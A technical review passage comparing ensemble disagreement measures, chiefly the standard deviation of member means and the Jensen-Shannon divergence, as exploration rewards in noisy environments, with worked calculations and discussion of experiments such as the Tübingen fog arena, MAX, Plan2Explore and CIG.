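Variance and entropy are each the lowest expected loss that any choice of *a* can achieve, but under different losses. If *a* is a single number and the loss is the squared error (*a* − *y*)², the best choice is the mean of *p*, and the expected loss is the variance of *p*. If *a* is a whole distribution and the loss is −log *a*(*y*), the best choice is *p* itself, and the expected loss is the entropy of *p*.

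For an ensemble, the loss function also determines the epistemic part of the uncertainty. An agent that does not know which member is right does best by using the mixture of all members. If it learned which one was right, it would switch to that member's prediction. The average reduction in loss from switching is the variance of the members' means under squared error and the JSD under log loss, so neither measure is an approximation of the other.

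Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, work this out for outcomes that fall into classes. Log loss leads to mutual information, and the *Brier loss*, a squared error on probabilities, leads to the average squared difference between the members and the mixture. For a yes/no outcome, this average is twice the variance of the predicted probabilities. It is 0.02 for the grip with predictions of 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.005 for the one with 0.01 and 0.11, so it ranks the two grips in the same order as the SD. They also consider the *zero-one loss*, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a correct one. With this loss, the first grip scores 0.1 and the second scores zero, because both members agree that the second will probably fail.

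In their experiments, no measure was best at every task. When ensembles trained on one set of images were used to recognise images from another, the log-loss measure did best, scoring 0.860 against 0.852 for Brier loss and 0.762 for zero-one loss, where guessing would score 0.5. For choosing training data, the zero-one measure consistently beat the others.

### The value of one more visit

Learning which member is right would usually take many visits, and the agent is choosing only the next one. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore recommends estimating how much a limited amount of new data would reduce the expected loss. In the map this is easy to calculate. After *n* visits, the estimated mean has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, so another visit reduces it by

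$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{\sigma^2}{n+1}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n(n+1)}.$$

The reduction in squared error is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ in the noisy region and 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ in the quiet one. An agent that aims to reduce squared error in physical units therefore gains 26 times as much from the noisy region, even after 100 visits there. Its preference for that region is reasonable, because the region has more error left to remove.

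Under log loss, another visit instead reduces the loss more in the quiet region, by a factor of about 16. Using the fitted mean and noise rather than the true ones adds about 1/*n* to the loss, so another visit removes about 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). This is 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ nats in the noisy region and 1.5 × 10⁻³ nats in the quiet one.

Each measure ranks the two visited regions correctly for its own loss, but the size of the score can mislead. The variance of the means is 100 times as high in the noisy region, while the reduction in squared error is only 26 times as large. If the agent's belief about a region's mean is roughly normal with variance *V*, one observation with noise σ reduces that variance by

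$$\frac{V^2}{V+\sigma^2}.$$

When *V*, the variance of the means, is much larger than σ², it is a good estimate of the value of one visit. This is the case in the unvisited regions, where visiting the wide region is worth about nine times as much as visiting the narrow one under squared error, even though their JSDs are almost equal. When *V* is small compared with σ², the value of a visit is close to *V*²/σ², so *V* alone overestimates the value of visiting noisy regions.

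A loss in physical units can also favour the quiet region. Suppose a robot succeeds only if the outcome lands within 0.1 of its prediction. In the quiet region, a perfect prediction of the mean succeeds 95.4% of the time, and an error of 0.01, the typical size after 25 visits, lowers this by 0.43 percentage points. In the noisy region, even a perfect prediction succeeds only 8.0% of the time, and the typical error of 0.1 lowers this by 0.04 percentage points. The error matters less in the noisy region because noise largely determines the outcome there, whatever the robot knows.

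Using the JSD involves a further approximation. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that expected information gain can be a poor estimate of how much a model's predictive entropy will fall in the long run. In tests on simple models with exact Bayesian updates, the estimate was closer to the true information gain from the next observation, which may be why it works well for choosing data a little at a time. Both estimates relied on the model's forecasts of future data and improved as those forecasts got better.

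### Dividing many visits between regions

An agent that can reach every region freely and always goes to the one with the highest score eventually has roughly equal scores everywhere. If the score is the SD of the means, σ²/*n* becomes equal across regions, so the number of visits *n* is proportional to σ². If the score is the JSD, every region gets the same number of visits. On the map, the noisy region has 400 times the variance of the quiet one, so an agent that maximises the SD would eventually visit it 400 times as often.

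That division is optimal when the goal is to estimate several averages and make the worst estimate as accurate as possible. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) study this problem in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*. One of their examples is a poll about several products, where people agree about some and disagree widely about others. They show that the largest expected squared error is lowest when the number of samples from each source is proportional to its variance.

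Their algorithm has to estimate the variances, so it adds an allowance for error to each estimate, divides by the number of samples, and samples wherever the resulting score is highest. Without the allowance, the score would be almost the square of the SD of the means. The allowance protects against the chance that the first few outcomes in a noisy region are close together. When that happens, all the resamples are similar, the SD is small, and an agent that explores by SD may stay away for a long time. The JSD is less vulnerable to this because the members would also predict little noise, and the small spread in their means would still be large relative to that noise.

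If the average error matters instead of the worst one, the best division of visits lies between those of the two measures. The sum of the errors σ²/*n* is lowest when another visit would reduce the error equally everywhere. For large *n*, this means that σ²/*n*² is equal everywhere, so the number of visits should be proportional to σ. *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech and Lazaric, 2019) uses this goal for an agent that has to travel between states, such as a single mobile station measuring pollution at several sites. Its algorithm repeatedly plans a route using a reward for each state. To calculate the reward, it adds an allowance for uncertainty to the estimated noise variance, then divides the total by the square of how often the agent has visited the state. *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes* (Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues, 2020) extends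 the problem to learning the environment's dynamics. It proposes a heuristic that covers all states and actions, giving each state-action pair a weight proportional to the noise in its transitions.

The table shows 40,100 visits divided between the noisy and quiet regions in each of these ways. Log losses are in nats, relative to a perfect model.

| Visits proportional to | Noisy | Quiet | Largest squared error | Sum of squared errors | Sum of extra log losses |
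|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² (equal SD of the means) | 40,000 | 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0100 |
| σ | 38,190 | 1,910 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Equal visits (equal JSD) | 20,050 | 20,050 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 |

The SD gives the best result for the largest squared error, and the JSD gives the best result for log loss. They always tie on the sum of squared errors because, with *K* regions and *N* visits, both ways of dividing the visits give *K*/*N* times the sum of the variances. Dividing the visits in proportion to σ gives a much smaller sum of squared errors and comes close to the best result for the largest squared error.

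The map suggests a simple way to get this intermediate division, which is to multiply the variance of the means by the JSD. The product is about (σ²/*n*)(1/*n*), or σ²/*n*², the quantity that should be equal everywhere. This holds only under the map's assumptions, and the product would not help where the JSD is near its ceiling or comes mostly from disagreement about very small noise levels.

### When a clean observation answers the same question

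So far, each region has had its own unknown mean. If two observations can be used to estimate the same unknown mean, the argument for preferring the noisier one no longer works.

*Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) shows this with *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. The paper duplicates every action in any such problem, so that each has a low-noise and a high-noise version with the same average reward. The agent learns more by trying the low-noise version, but two standard algorithms do not favor it. UCB picks the action with the highest plausible average reward, and Thompson sampling draws a plausible model at random and picks the action that is best under it. Both choose based only on average rewards, which are equal for the two versions.

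The SD of the means has the same limitation. Suppose two versions of an action share an unknown mean but have noises of 0.05 and 1, and the SD of the means is 0.1 for both. One observation of the low-noise version would reduce the variance of the agent's belief from 0.01 to 0.002, while one observation of the high-noise version would reduce it only to 0.0099. The information gain, ½ log(1 + *V*/σ²), is 0.80 nats for the low-noise version and 0.005 for the high-noise one. In this case, an agent that aims to reduce squared error should also choose the version with the higher information gain.

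A real ensemble encounters a mix of both situations. Its networks use the same weights in every state, so a clean observation in one state can improve predictions in a noisy state nearby, but only to the extent that the two states have something in common. *CAAL* (2026), which chooses training data for atmospheric predictions with varying noise, notes that existing methods either avoid noisy inputs or pursue reducible uncertainty, and typically don't balance the two explicitly.

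Kirschner and Krause's agent chooses actions for which the square of the expected loss in reward is small compared with the information gain. They tested several versions on problems with 30 actions, each with its own noise level between 0.1 and 1, and averaged the results over 500 trials. The version that sought information about the action UCB would have chosen lost less reward than UCB, even when UCB gave noisy observations less weight in its estimates.

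When all actions were equally noisy, this version did about as well as UCB, but a version that sought information about the whole reward function explored too much. Kirschner and Krause suggest that the latter collected information regardless of where the best action might be. Even a correctly calculated information gain can therefore lead an agent to the wrong region if it measures information that the task does not require.

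## A direct comparison: an agent in a world with fog

Fedor Scholz, Erik Ayari, Johannes Bertram and Martin Butz of the University of Tübingen compared the two measures in *Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning*, a peer-reviewed conference paper from 2024. Their agents had the same world, networks and planner, and differed only in what they tried to maximise while exploring. The agent that maximised the JSD avoided the noisy part of the world the most and learned the rest of it best. The experiment does not establish which property of the JSD led to these results.

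### The vehicle and its world

The agent is a round vehicle that glides around a two-dimensional arena. Four jets accelerate it in the four diagonal directions, and its inertia keeps it moving after a push. Borders and obstacles block its way, and force fields accelerate it to the left or right. Unlike these effects, which the agent can learn, fog adds normally distributed noise to the position the agent observes.

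The 2024 paper does not give the size of this noise, but *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* (Scholz, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the simulator. In that version, the arena measured 3 by 2 units, the vehicle moved at most about 0.23 units per step, and the fog added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. A change in position is the difference between two noisy readings, so in fog the noise in each coordinate of the change has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, which is about six times the farthest the vehicle could move in one step.

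A model can still learn a little from this fog, including how large the noise is. The noise in one reading affects two successive changes, with opposite signs, so a vehicle that seems to jump to the right will probably seem to jump back. Given the last observed change, a model can predict that the next one will be about minus half of it, which lowers the standard deviation of its errors from 1.41 to 1.22.

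### The model and the planner

The psychologist James Gibson used *affordance* to mean something that the environment lets an animal do. Scholz, Ayari, Bertram and Butz use the word more broadly, for anything in the surroundings that changes the outcome of an action. Their vehicle measures the distance to the nearest obstacle or terrain in eight directions. One small network compresses these measurements into five numbers, the affordance code. A second network takes the code, the last change in position and the jet commands, and predicts the mean and noise of the next change in position. Both networks train together on the negative log-likelihood.

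The researchers first tested how far the sensors should reach. When the sensors reached across the whole arena, the networks partly memorised where things were and predicted significantly worse in a second arena with the same kinds of terrain in different places. The exploration experiments therefore used short-range sensors.

The agent also has a complete map, so it can look up what its sensors would measure at any position it imagines. It knows where the fog is and only has to learn what fog does. It plans with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws many random sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, and scores the results. It then draws new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats this several times. In the 2022 version, the agent looked 20 steps ahead, carried out the first action of the best sequence, and planned again.

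### Three objectives and a baseline

Each agent starts with recordings of a vehicle that drives at random. The random driver tends to hold each jet command for a few steps, which spreads it fairly evenly over the arena. After every epoch of training, an exploring agent replaces the oldest 5% of the recordings with new ones, which it collects by maximising one of three scores:

- the average predicted noise, $\frac1M\sum_i\sigma_i$, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty
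- the SD of the means
- the JSD between the members' predictions

The random baseline kept its original recordings throughout. The researchers ran each condition with five random seeds and trained an ensemble of five networks for each seed.

With this schedule, an exploring agent has replaced all its random recordings after 20 epochs. Over the 60 epochs of the published learning curves, it collects three times as much data as the training set holds, while the baseline gets no new data. The comparison with the baseline therefore partly measures the value of fresh data, a problem that the comparison between the SD and the JSD does not have.

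Replacing recordings could also make the networks forget what they have learned, although the researchers did not observe a severe loss of this kind, known as catastrophic forgetting. If an agent stays away from a region for 20 epochs, it has no data left from there, and its networks could start to disagree about that region again. The scores may therefore depend on how often the agent has visited a region recently as well as on its total number of visits.

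The paper does not mention bootstrap resampling, so the five networks probably differ only in their random initial weights and the randomness of training. If so, the noise in the fog affects the SD of the means only through these two sources of randomness, and less than it would with resampling. This may be why the agent that maximised the SD did not simply settle in the fog.

### What the agents did

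Heat maps of the vehicle's positions show that the agent that maximised the average predicted noise spent the most time in the fog. The SD agent concentrated more on the other terrain and partly avoided the fog. The JSD agent avoided the fog the most and covered the rest of the arena relatively evenly.

The researchers then measured how well each ensemble predicted movements in a second arena. The JSD agent learned fastest and reached the lowest loss. The SD agent and the random baseline came next, and the agent that sought predicted noise had the highest loss.

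Caron and colleagues report a similar contrast in a small regression problem. In a region with plenty of data but high noise, the entropy of the ensemble's prediction rose sharply, while the expected information gain stayed low. Both experiments show that an agent should not seek out total or aleatoric uncertainty. Caron and colleagues did not include the SD of the means in this experiment, so the fog experiment is more direct evidence that the JSD can outperform it.

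### How the researchers chose the test

The original test data came from the same random driver as the initial training data. None of the exploring agents drove as fast as this driver, so they had little experience of the speeds in the test data. The researchers therefore slowed the driver down for the test. They also counted only the moments when the vehicle was inside a rectangle drawn to focus on learnable effects rather than fog. They do not report results for the original test.

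Lower speeds improve every exploring agent's performance relative to the random baseline, but the JSD has no obvious advantage over the SD. The rectangle matters more, because an agent that spends less time in the fog collects more data about the relevant places.

Some restriction is reasonable. Suppose a network has hardly seen any fog and predicts a noise of 0.1 there. With the noise of the 2022 simulator, a typical error of 1.4 would add 1.4²/(2 × 0.1²), or 98 nats, to the loss for one coordinate. The published curves span only about 5 nats, so a few foggy moments could determine the result of the whole comparison. But that result might go against the JSD agent, which had seen the least fog recently.

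Knowing about fog can also help an agent reach a goal. In the 2022 experiments, Scholz and colleagues gave their agent a target and a strong preference for predictable paths. The agent used its predicted noise to steer around the fog, which it could not have done without first learning how noisy fog is. In most runs it reached the target without touching any fog.

The choice of loss may also favour the JSD, because the test used the negative log-likelihood, which is the loss that the JSD matches. Squared error, which matches the variance of the means, might have produced a smaller gap or a different order. Both losses would be easy to report.

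The size of the gap is also uncertain. The learning curves show averages over five seeds with bands of one standard deviation, and the paper reports no significance test comparing the objectives. Five seeds can be enough for a significant result. If every JSD run had ended with a lower loss than every SD run, a two-sided rank test would give *p* = 2/252, or about 0.008. But the paper does not list the individual runs or report what share of its time each agent spent in the fog.

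### How did they compute the JSD?

The paper defines the JSD but does not explain how the researchers computed it for a mixture of normal distributions. Random sampling would have added noise to the score, and moment matching would have removed the upper limit that the paper lists among the JSD's advantages.

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. It measures the disagreement among ten networks with the absolute value of the Jensen-Rényi formula. This removes negative scores, but the score is still zero wherever the formula crosses zero. Two networks that predict the same mean, with noises that differ by a factor of six, score almost zero even though their predictions are very different. If the fog experiment had used a score like this, disagreement about the noise would have had an erratic effect on the agent.

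### Why did the JSD agent avoid the fog?

The researchers expected the JSD to do best because it compares whole distributions, whereas the SD ignores disagreement about the noise. But the JSD also measures disagreement about the mean relative to the noise, which alone would make fog unattractive. Both effects appear in the earlier approximation for members that nearly agree, $\mathrm{Var}(\mu)/(2\sigma^2)+\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)/\sigma^2$.

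The Var(σ) term is never negative, so disagreement about the noise in the fog can only raise the fog's score. This term could keep the agent out of the fog only by raising the scores of other places more. Dividing by σ² lowers the fog's score directly, so it seems the more likely reason the agent avoided the fog, although either effect could have helped the agent learn the rest of the arena.

The JSD's upper limit may also have contributed. The losses in the learning curves range from about −7 to −12. If the loss is the full negative log-likelihood, summed over both coordinates, a value of −11 corresponds to errors of about 0.001 units. With predicted noise that small, the distributions of members whose means are 0.005 units apart barely overlap, and the JSD is close to its ceiling of log 5. Many clear places would then have almost the same score, so the agent might well cover them evenly.

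The Tübingen group does not seem to have published a follow-up that separates these explanations. Scholz's university page lists the 2022 and 2024 papers and nothing later. None of the ten representative publications in Butz's *Curriculum vitae* (2026) continues the experiment, but he has about 300 publications in total.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing experiment would run the same agent with four scores, which combine the two differences between the SD and the JSD in every possible way:

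| | Not divided by the noise | Divided by the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the mean only | √Var(μ), the SD of the means | ½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) |
| Disagreement about the mean and the noise | √(Var(μ) + 2 Var(σ)) | JSD |

The logarithmic score is the reward from *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, except that σ² is here the average variance that the members predict in each state. That paper found that the logarithm and the plain sum of the variances performed similarly as rewards. Its theory assumes a fixed noise level, so the comparison could not show what happens when only some places are foggy.

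Multiplying the approximation for the JSD by 2σ² gives the score that includes both kinds of disagreement but no division. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar score, the variance of the predicted means plus the variance of the predicted noise variances. If positions are in metres, that formula adds square metres to metres to the fourth power, so the balance between the two parts depends on the units. Using Var(σ) avoids this because it is also in square metres. The paper's planner has a separate penalty that keeps it away from noise, and this experiment would have to leave that penalty out.

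If dividing by the noise explains the result, only the agents with the logarithmic score and the JSD should avoid the fog. If disagreement about the noise explains it, the agents with the JSD and √(Var(μ) + 2 Var(σ)) should avoid the fog, but the one with the logarithmic score should not. It may also be that only the JSD works, because it combines the two. A fifth agent could maximise the moment-matched version of the JSD, which is nearly the same when the members agree but has no ceiling. If it covered the clear terrain much less evenly than the JSD agent, the ceiling would be part of the explanation.

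Several patches of fog with different noise levels would make the test more informative. An agent whose score is divided by the noise should avoid the thickest fog most. One patch could also have noise that changes with position in a complicated but learnable way. Agents whose scores include disagreement about the noise should spend more time there than agents whose scores don't.

The random baseline should receive 5% new random recordings per epoch, like the other agents. The researchers should choose the test data before seeing any results and report the loss separately for clear terrain and fog, at both the original and the lower speeds. They should also state how they compute the JSD. Sampling would work in two dimensions if they average log(*p*ᵢ/*p̄*), the less noisy of the two estimates.

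If the trained ensembles still exist, the researchers could also run a check that needs no new exploration. They could compute all four scores for the same grid of positions and actions at several points during training, and compare how high the fog ranks under each score. If it ranked as low under the logarithmic score as under the JSD, we could explain why the agent stayed away without appealing to disagreement about the noise.

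## What other exploration experiments show

Other exploration experiments are larger and better known than the fog experiment, but they mostly compare ensemble disagreement with prediction error or total uncertainty, which are easy to outperform in a noisy world. The conclusions we can draw from them about the SD of the means and the JSD depend on which scores the agents maximised and where the noise was.

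### Planning in an imagined world

Shyam and colleagues built an agent called MAX that uses its ensemble to simulate taking actions from its current state. At each simulated step, it picks a member at random, draws the next state from that member's prediction, and uses the members' disagreement as the reward. It then finds a policy that earns a lot of this reward, follows it in the real environment, and adds the results to its training data. The researchers contrast MAX with *reactive* agents, which learn only from rewards for transitions they have already made.

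The first test was a chain of 50 states. The agent starts in the second state from the left, and in about half the states the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped, so it cannot reach the far end by always choosing "right". Each episode lasts 59 steps, and the agent acts randomly in the first three episodes. MAX explored every transition in about 15 episodes, while two reactive agents explored 40% of them in 60 episodes. One reactive agent received a bonus the first time it made each transition. The other kept ten estimates of each action's value and followed a different one in each episode.

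MAX used the true JSD here, because its three networks predicted a probability for each possible next state. But the competing methods had no model to plan with, so the result mainly shows the value of planning. The variance of the predicted probabilities would probably have worked just as well. When all three networks are certain about the next state, both measures rank the possible levels of disagreement in the same order. The JSD is 0 nats if the networks agree, 0.637 if they split two to one, and 1.099 if they all differ. The variance, summed over the possible next states, is 0, 0.444 and 0.667 in the same cases.

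Shyam and colleagues then turned the leftmost state into a trap, where both actions are equally likely to leave the agent in place or move it one state to the right. MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly. The researchers explain that each network's predictions for the trap depended on which outcomes it had seen, so the networks disagreed about a state next to the agent's starting point. This disagreement outweighed the weaker signal from the unexplored states on the right.

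So the JSD reduces the attraction of noise but does not remove it. If each member trained on its own resample, *n* visits to the trap would leave a JSD of about 1/(2*n*), or 0.05 nats after ten visits. The other transitions in the chain always have the same outcome, so the members can agree on them almost immediately. (The networks in this experiment shared all their data, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

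### Simulated robots with the same noise everywhere

For continuous movements, Shyam and colleagues replaced the JSD with the Jensen-Rényi divergence and used 32 networks. One robot was a four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze, and the other was a "half cheetah", a flat two-legged runner. MAX competed with four other ways of exploring:

- an agent that also planned in imagination, but was rewarded for the variance of its sampled trajectories
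- a reactive agent rewarded for the Jensen-Rényi divergence
- a reactive agent rewarded for prediction error
- random actions

MAX reached the far end of the maze in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, when the reactive agents were only about halfway. For the cheetah, the researchers tested whether they could use the models learned during exploration to make it run or flip. Random exploration was enough for running but not for flipping. In both environments the two planning agents did better than the reactive ones, and MAX did noticeably better than the other planning agent, which used trajectory variance.

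The competing method in this last result sampled imagined futures from the members' predicted distributions and measured their spread at each time step. By the law of total variance, this spread includes the predicted noise as well as the disagreement between the means, so the result does not compare the JSD with the SD of the means.

Suppose two members predict means of 0 and 0.2 in each of two places, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the quiet place and 1 in the noisy one. The variance of sampled outcomes is 0.02 in the quiet place and 1.01 in the noisy one, so the trajectory-variance agent would strongly prefer the noisy place. The SD of the means is 0.1 in both places, while the JSD is 0.337 nats in the quiet place and 0.005 in the noisy one. The trajectory-variance agent's weakness is therefore little evidence about how well the SD of the means would work.

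The robots' world also had no especially noisy region, because Shyam and colleagues added normally distributed noise of the same size to every state. This raises the variance of a single step equally everywhere, so the rival's disadvantage probably came from noise that built up over several imagined steps, or from errors in the predicted noise. MAX used the rescaling with λ = 0.1, which makes the predicted noise almost constant, so its score depended mainly on the distances between the means. The experiment supports rewarding disagreement instead of total spread more strongly than it supports either measure of disagreement over the other.

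The comparison between MAX and the reactive agent with the same divergence is cleaner, because the two share a reward and differ only in the imagined practice. How an agent uses its disagreement score can evidently matter a lot.

### Disagreement against prediction error

Pathak and colleagues compared the variance of the means, which is the square of the SD, with prediction error as a reward for exploration. They first used pairs of handwritten digits like those in Mavor-Parker and colleagues' experiment, where only the digit that follows a 1 is random. After many examples, the prediction-error reward was still higher for the 1s, but the variance of the five networks' predictions had fallen almost to zero for both digits, as it should once there is nothing left to learn.

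They also used a version of the virtual maze to which Burda and colleagues had added a television. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal in addition to its intrinsic reward. The variance and prediction-error agents did about equally well without the television, but the variance agent did better with it.

The results were similar in Atari games. The researchers added randomness with "sticky" actions, which made the game equally likely at each step to carry out the agent's new action or repeat the previous one. The variance agent outperformed the prediction-error agents, although it started slightly more slowly in Pong. In the ordinary, nearly deterministic games, it performed as well as the alternatives or slightly better.

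In the Atari experiments, Pathak and colleagues also measured disagreement with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a single network to produce several different predictions. Rewarding the agent for this disagreement did not work as well as rewarding it for disagreement among five separately trained networks. How the ensemble members are produced can therefore matter, as well as the formula that compares them.

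In an experiment with a real robot arm, the agents were tested on objects not seen during training. After 700 interactions, about 67% of the variance agent's actions touched an object, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for a prediction-error agent.

But these two trained agents also differed in how they learned. The variance depends only on the networks' predictions, so the agent rewarded for it could learn by calculating directly how a small change in an action would change the reward. Prediction error depends on the real outcome, so the other agent had to learn by trial and error. In a simulated version of the task, an agent using the direct method learned about ten times faster than one using trial and error with the same disagreement reward. Much of the gap between 67% and 1% may therefore come from the learning method. The Jensen-Rényi formula would also allow direct calculation,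 since it too depends only on predictions.

### The JSD against total entropy

Caron and colleagues, by contrast, tested the JSD but not the SD of the means. They added noise to Mountain Car, a task in which the agent drives a car out of a valley. The noise was the same size everywhere in one version, and larger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley in the other.

They first let the car move at random and tracked three scores as the ensemble learned. The JSD fell towards zero at nearly the same pace in both versions. Prediction error and the entropy of the mixture levelled off at higher values, and the entropy stayed higher when the noise varied.

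They then let an agent plan 100 steps ahead, using either the JSD or the mixture's entropy as its intrinsic reward. The table shows how many of 20 runs reached the goal in fewer than 1,000 steps. The last column gives the result of Fisher's exact test on these counts.

| Noise | JSD | Entropy of the mixture | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 17 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Varying with speed and position | 18 | 8 | 0.002 |

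The JSD was clearly the better reward, but the gap under constant noise is surprising. If every member predicted the same noise in every state, the mixture's entropy would equal the JSD plus a constant, and the two scores would rank all states identically. Caron and colleagues point out that approximation errors can distort these estimates. For example, the members may predict different amounts of noise in different states even when the real noise is constant. The JSD subtracts the members' average entropy from the mixture's entropy, which removes much of this error.

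The added constant can also affect behavior, because Mountain Car ends when the car reaches the goal and a positive bonus at every step gives the agent a reason to delay. Whether this affected the results depends on how the imagined trajectories handled the goal.

The JSD's lead grew from seven runs to ten when the noise varied between states, as one would expect, but with 20 runs per condition a change of three could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that subtracting the members' entropy helps, but it does not measure how much of the benefit depends on this variation in noise.

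In a later experiment with a chain of 50 states, Caron and colleagues compared ensembles with Gaussian processes, which provide an exact posterior, and with a hybrid of Gaussian processes and neural networks. The alternatives did only slightly better, so an ensemble's approximate information gain was good enough for this task. In a chain of 100 states, the planning agents visited every state in about 150 steps, compared with 100 for the shortest possible route.

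In four mazes with a single reward at the goal, planning without an intrinsic reward helped little. The agent that combined planning with the JSD generally reached the goal in the fewest steps, ahead of the agent that used the JSD without planning. Its advantage was smallest in an open maze without obstacles. It was also the only agent to reach the goal in both a small and a large open maze with an ant robot, where the agents received an extra reward to encourage walking. These results support the JSD as an intrinsic reward, but another disagreement measure might have worked just as well.

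### Twelve tasks with and without a noisy TV

Joseph and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They gave seven agents the same world model, removed all task rewards, and tested each agent on 12 tasks with five random seeds per task, for a total of 420 runs. Six tasks came from MiniGrid, where an agent walks through rooms, opens doors and carries objects. The other six involved an ant robot in a maze or a robot arm that moved cubes, pressed buttons or opened drawers.

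Five of the tasks had a noisy TV that the agent controlled. In MiniGrid, the "drop" action, which had no other use, randomly changed the colours of the floor or an orb. The ant could change the colours of the maze walls by moving one joint in a certain way while staying in place. In the button puzzle, pressing the centre button gave the robot arm a new random appearance.

One of the agents was Plan2Explore, which uses the variance of the means as its reward. The new agent, CIG, used the same ensemble but scored each step *t* of an imagined trajectory as

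$$r_t = \log\big(K_t+\sigma^2d-R_t\big).$$

$K_t$ is the variance of the members' means, summed over the *d* dimensions. The noise estimate $\sigma^2$ is the same for all states. $R_t$ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the trajectory already cover, so if the agent plans to visit the same uncertain region twice, the second visit adds much less.

In MiniGrid, Plan2Explore and CIG kept completing tasks despite the noisy TV, and CIG did better on all three tasks. The noisy TV reduced every other agent to almost no successes, including one that multiplied Plan2Explore's variance by a bonus for states it had not yet seen in the current episode. A reward that resists noise by itself can therefore fail when combined with a second signal.

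Results were more mixed when nothing was random. CIG completed a seven-room task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. On a task with locked doors and hidden keys, an agent that tried to spread its visits widely did about twice as well as CIG, but this advantage disappeared when the floor started changing colour. Plan2Explore covered the arm's simplest set of objects before CIG.

The most interesting result for the SD comes from the ant's maze, where Plan2Explore covered less of the maze when the wall colours changed at random, while CIG kept nearly all its coverage. Joseph and colleagues write that both ensemble agents are immune to the noisy TV by construction, because members agree about randomness they cannot predict. But the members' means agree only after enough data and training, and random wall colours also make the world model harder to learn. These problems affected both agents,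 so they do not explain the difference in coverage. Perhaps the ant could earn Plan2Explore's reward by changing the colours repeatedly, while CIG discounted the repetitions.

On a task chosen at random from the 12, CIG had a better than 79% chance of beating any given rival. The evidence does not support crediting this to the noise estimate in its formula. The researchers compared two simplified versions of CIG in the ant's maze. Neither version had the discount for repetition, and one also lacked the noise estimate. Their confidence intervals overlapped throughout training, and the version without the noise estimate was slightly ahead by the end. Removing the discount did slow exploration. The researchers did not test a version that kept the discount but removed the noise estimate, so the estimate might still help when combined with the discount.

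### Why one noise constant is not a test of the JSD

Adding the same constant to every state's disagreement and then taking the logarithm does not change the order of the states, as Joseph and colleagues point out when they analyse their rankings.

The constant does affect sums along a path. Suppose $\sigma^2d$ is 1, one path has disagreements of 9 and 0, and another has 3 and 3. Plan2Explore scores the first path higher, at 9 against 6. With the logarithm and no discount for repetition, the second path scores higher, at 2.77 against 2.30. The constant therefore makes an agent favour steady disagreement over a single large disagreement, but this does not help it recognise a noisy state.

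Simply replacing the constant with a separate noise estimate for each state would make matters worse. The formula leaves out the members' own entropy, which is harmless only while that entropy is constant. For two states with $K_t=1$, where $\sigma^2d$ is 1 in the first and 100 in the second, the formula gives log 2, or 0.69, for the first and log 101, or 4.62, for the second, so an agent would seek out noise. Subtracting $\log(\sigma^2d)$ fixes this, giving scores of 0.69 and 0.01. A test of state-by-state normalisation needs to include this subtraction.

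The JSD of a five-member ensemble is at most log 5 nats, whether it is computed over one step or a whole trajectory. In a latent state with hundreds of dimensions, one observation may already identify the right member, which leaves little reward for later steps. Joseph and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up the variance over all dimensions, as the usual variance reward does. In the same experiment, they also tried keeping the full covariance matrix, which is closer to the formula for information gain, but the ant then stopped reaching new areas early in training.

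This suggests that a more faithful estimate of information about five networks can be less useful for exploring a large environment. But it doesn't show that the JSD would fail in the same way if an agent computed it separately for each step.

### Unfamiliar states in PPO agents

Disagreement can also serve as a warning that an agent has entered a state unlike those it trained on. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, studied this for agents trained with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured disagreement among the actions proposed by several versions of the policy, rather than among predictions of the next state.

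They found that the entropy of the averaged policy was an unreliable warning signal, because it can be high when two actions are equally good, even in a familiar state. They therefore focused on the standard deviation of the policies' outputs.

For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, replacing the SD with the JSD could hardly make a difference. Each policy outputs a normal distribution whose mean depends on the state but whose noise does not. When the policies nearly agree, the JSD is then approximately

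$$\mathrm{JSD}\approx\sum_j\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j)}{2\sigma_j^2}+\text{constant},$$

where *j* runs over the dimensions of the action. The division by noise is the same in every state, and so is any disagreement about the noise. A warning system that raises an alarm above some threshold depends only on how it ranks states, so with a single action dimension the SD and the JSD would raise nearly the same alarms.

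With several dimensions, the two measures still differ slightly, because Bykovets and colleagues average the SDs of the dimensions, while the JSD adds up variances. Suppose the SDs are 0.2 and 0 in one state and 0.1 in both dimensions of another. The average is 0.1 in each state, but if the noise is equal in both dimensions, the JSD is twice as high in the first state. Even so, if the two measures gave nearly the same results, this would follow from the design of the policies and would not show how the measures compare in worlds where the noise varies.

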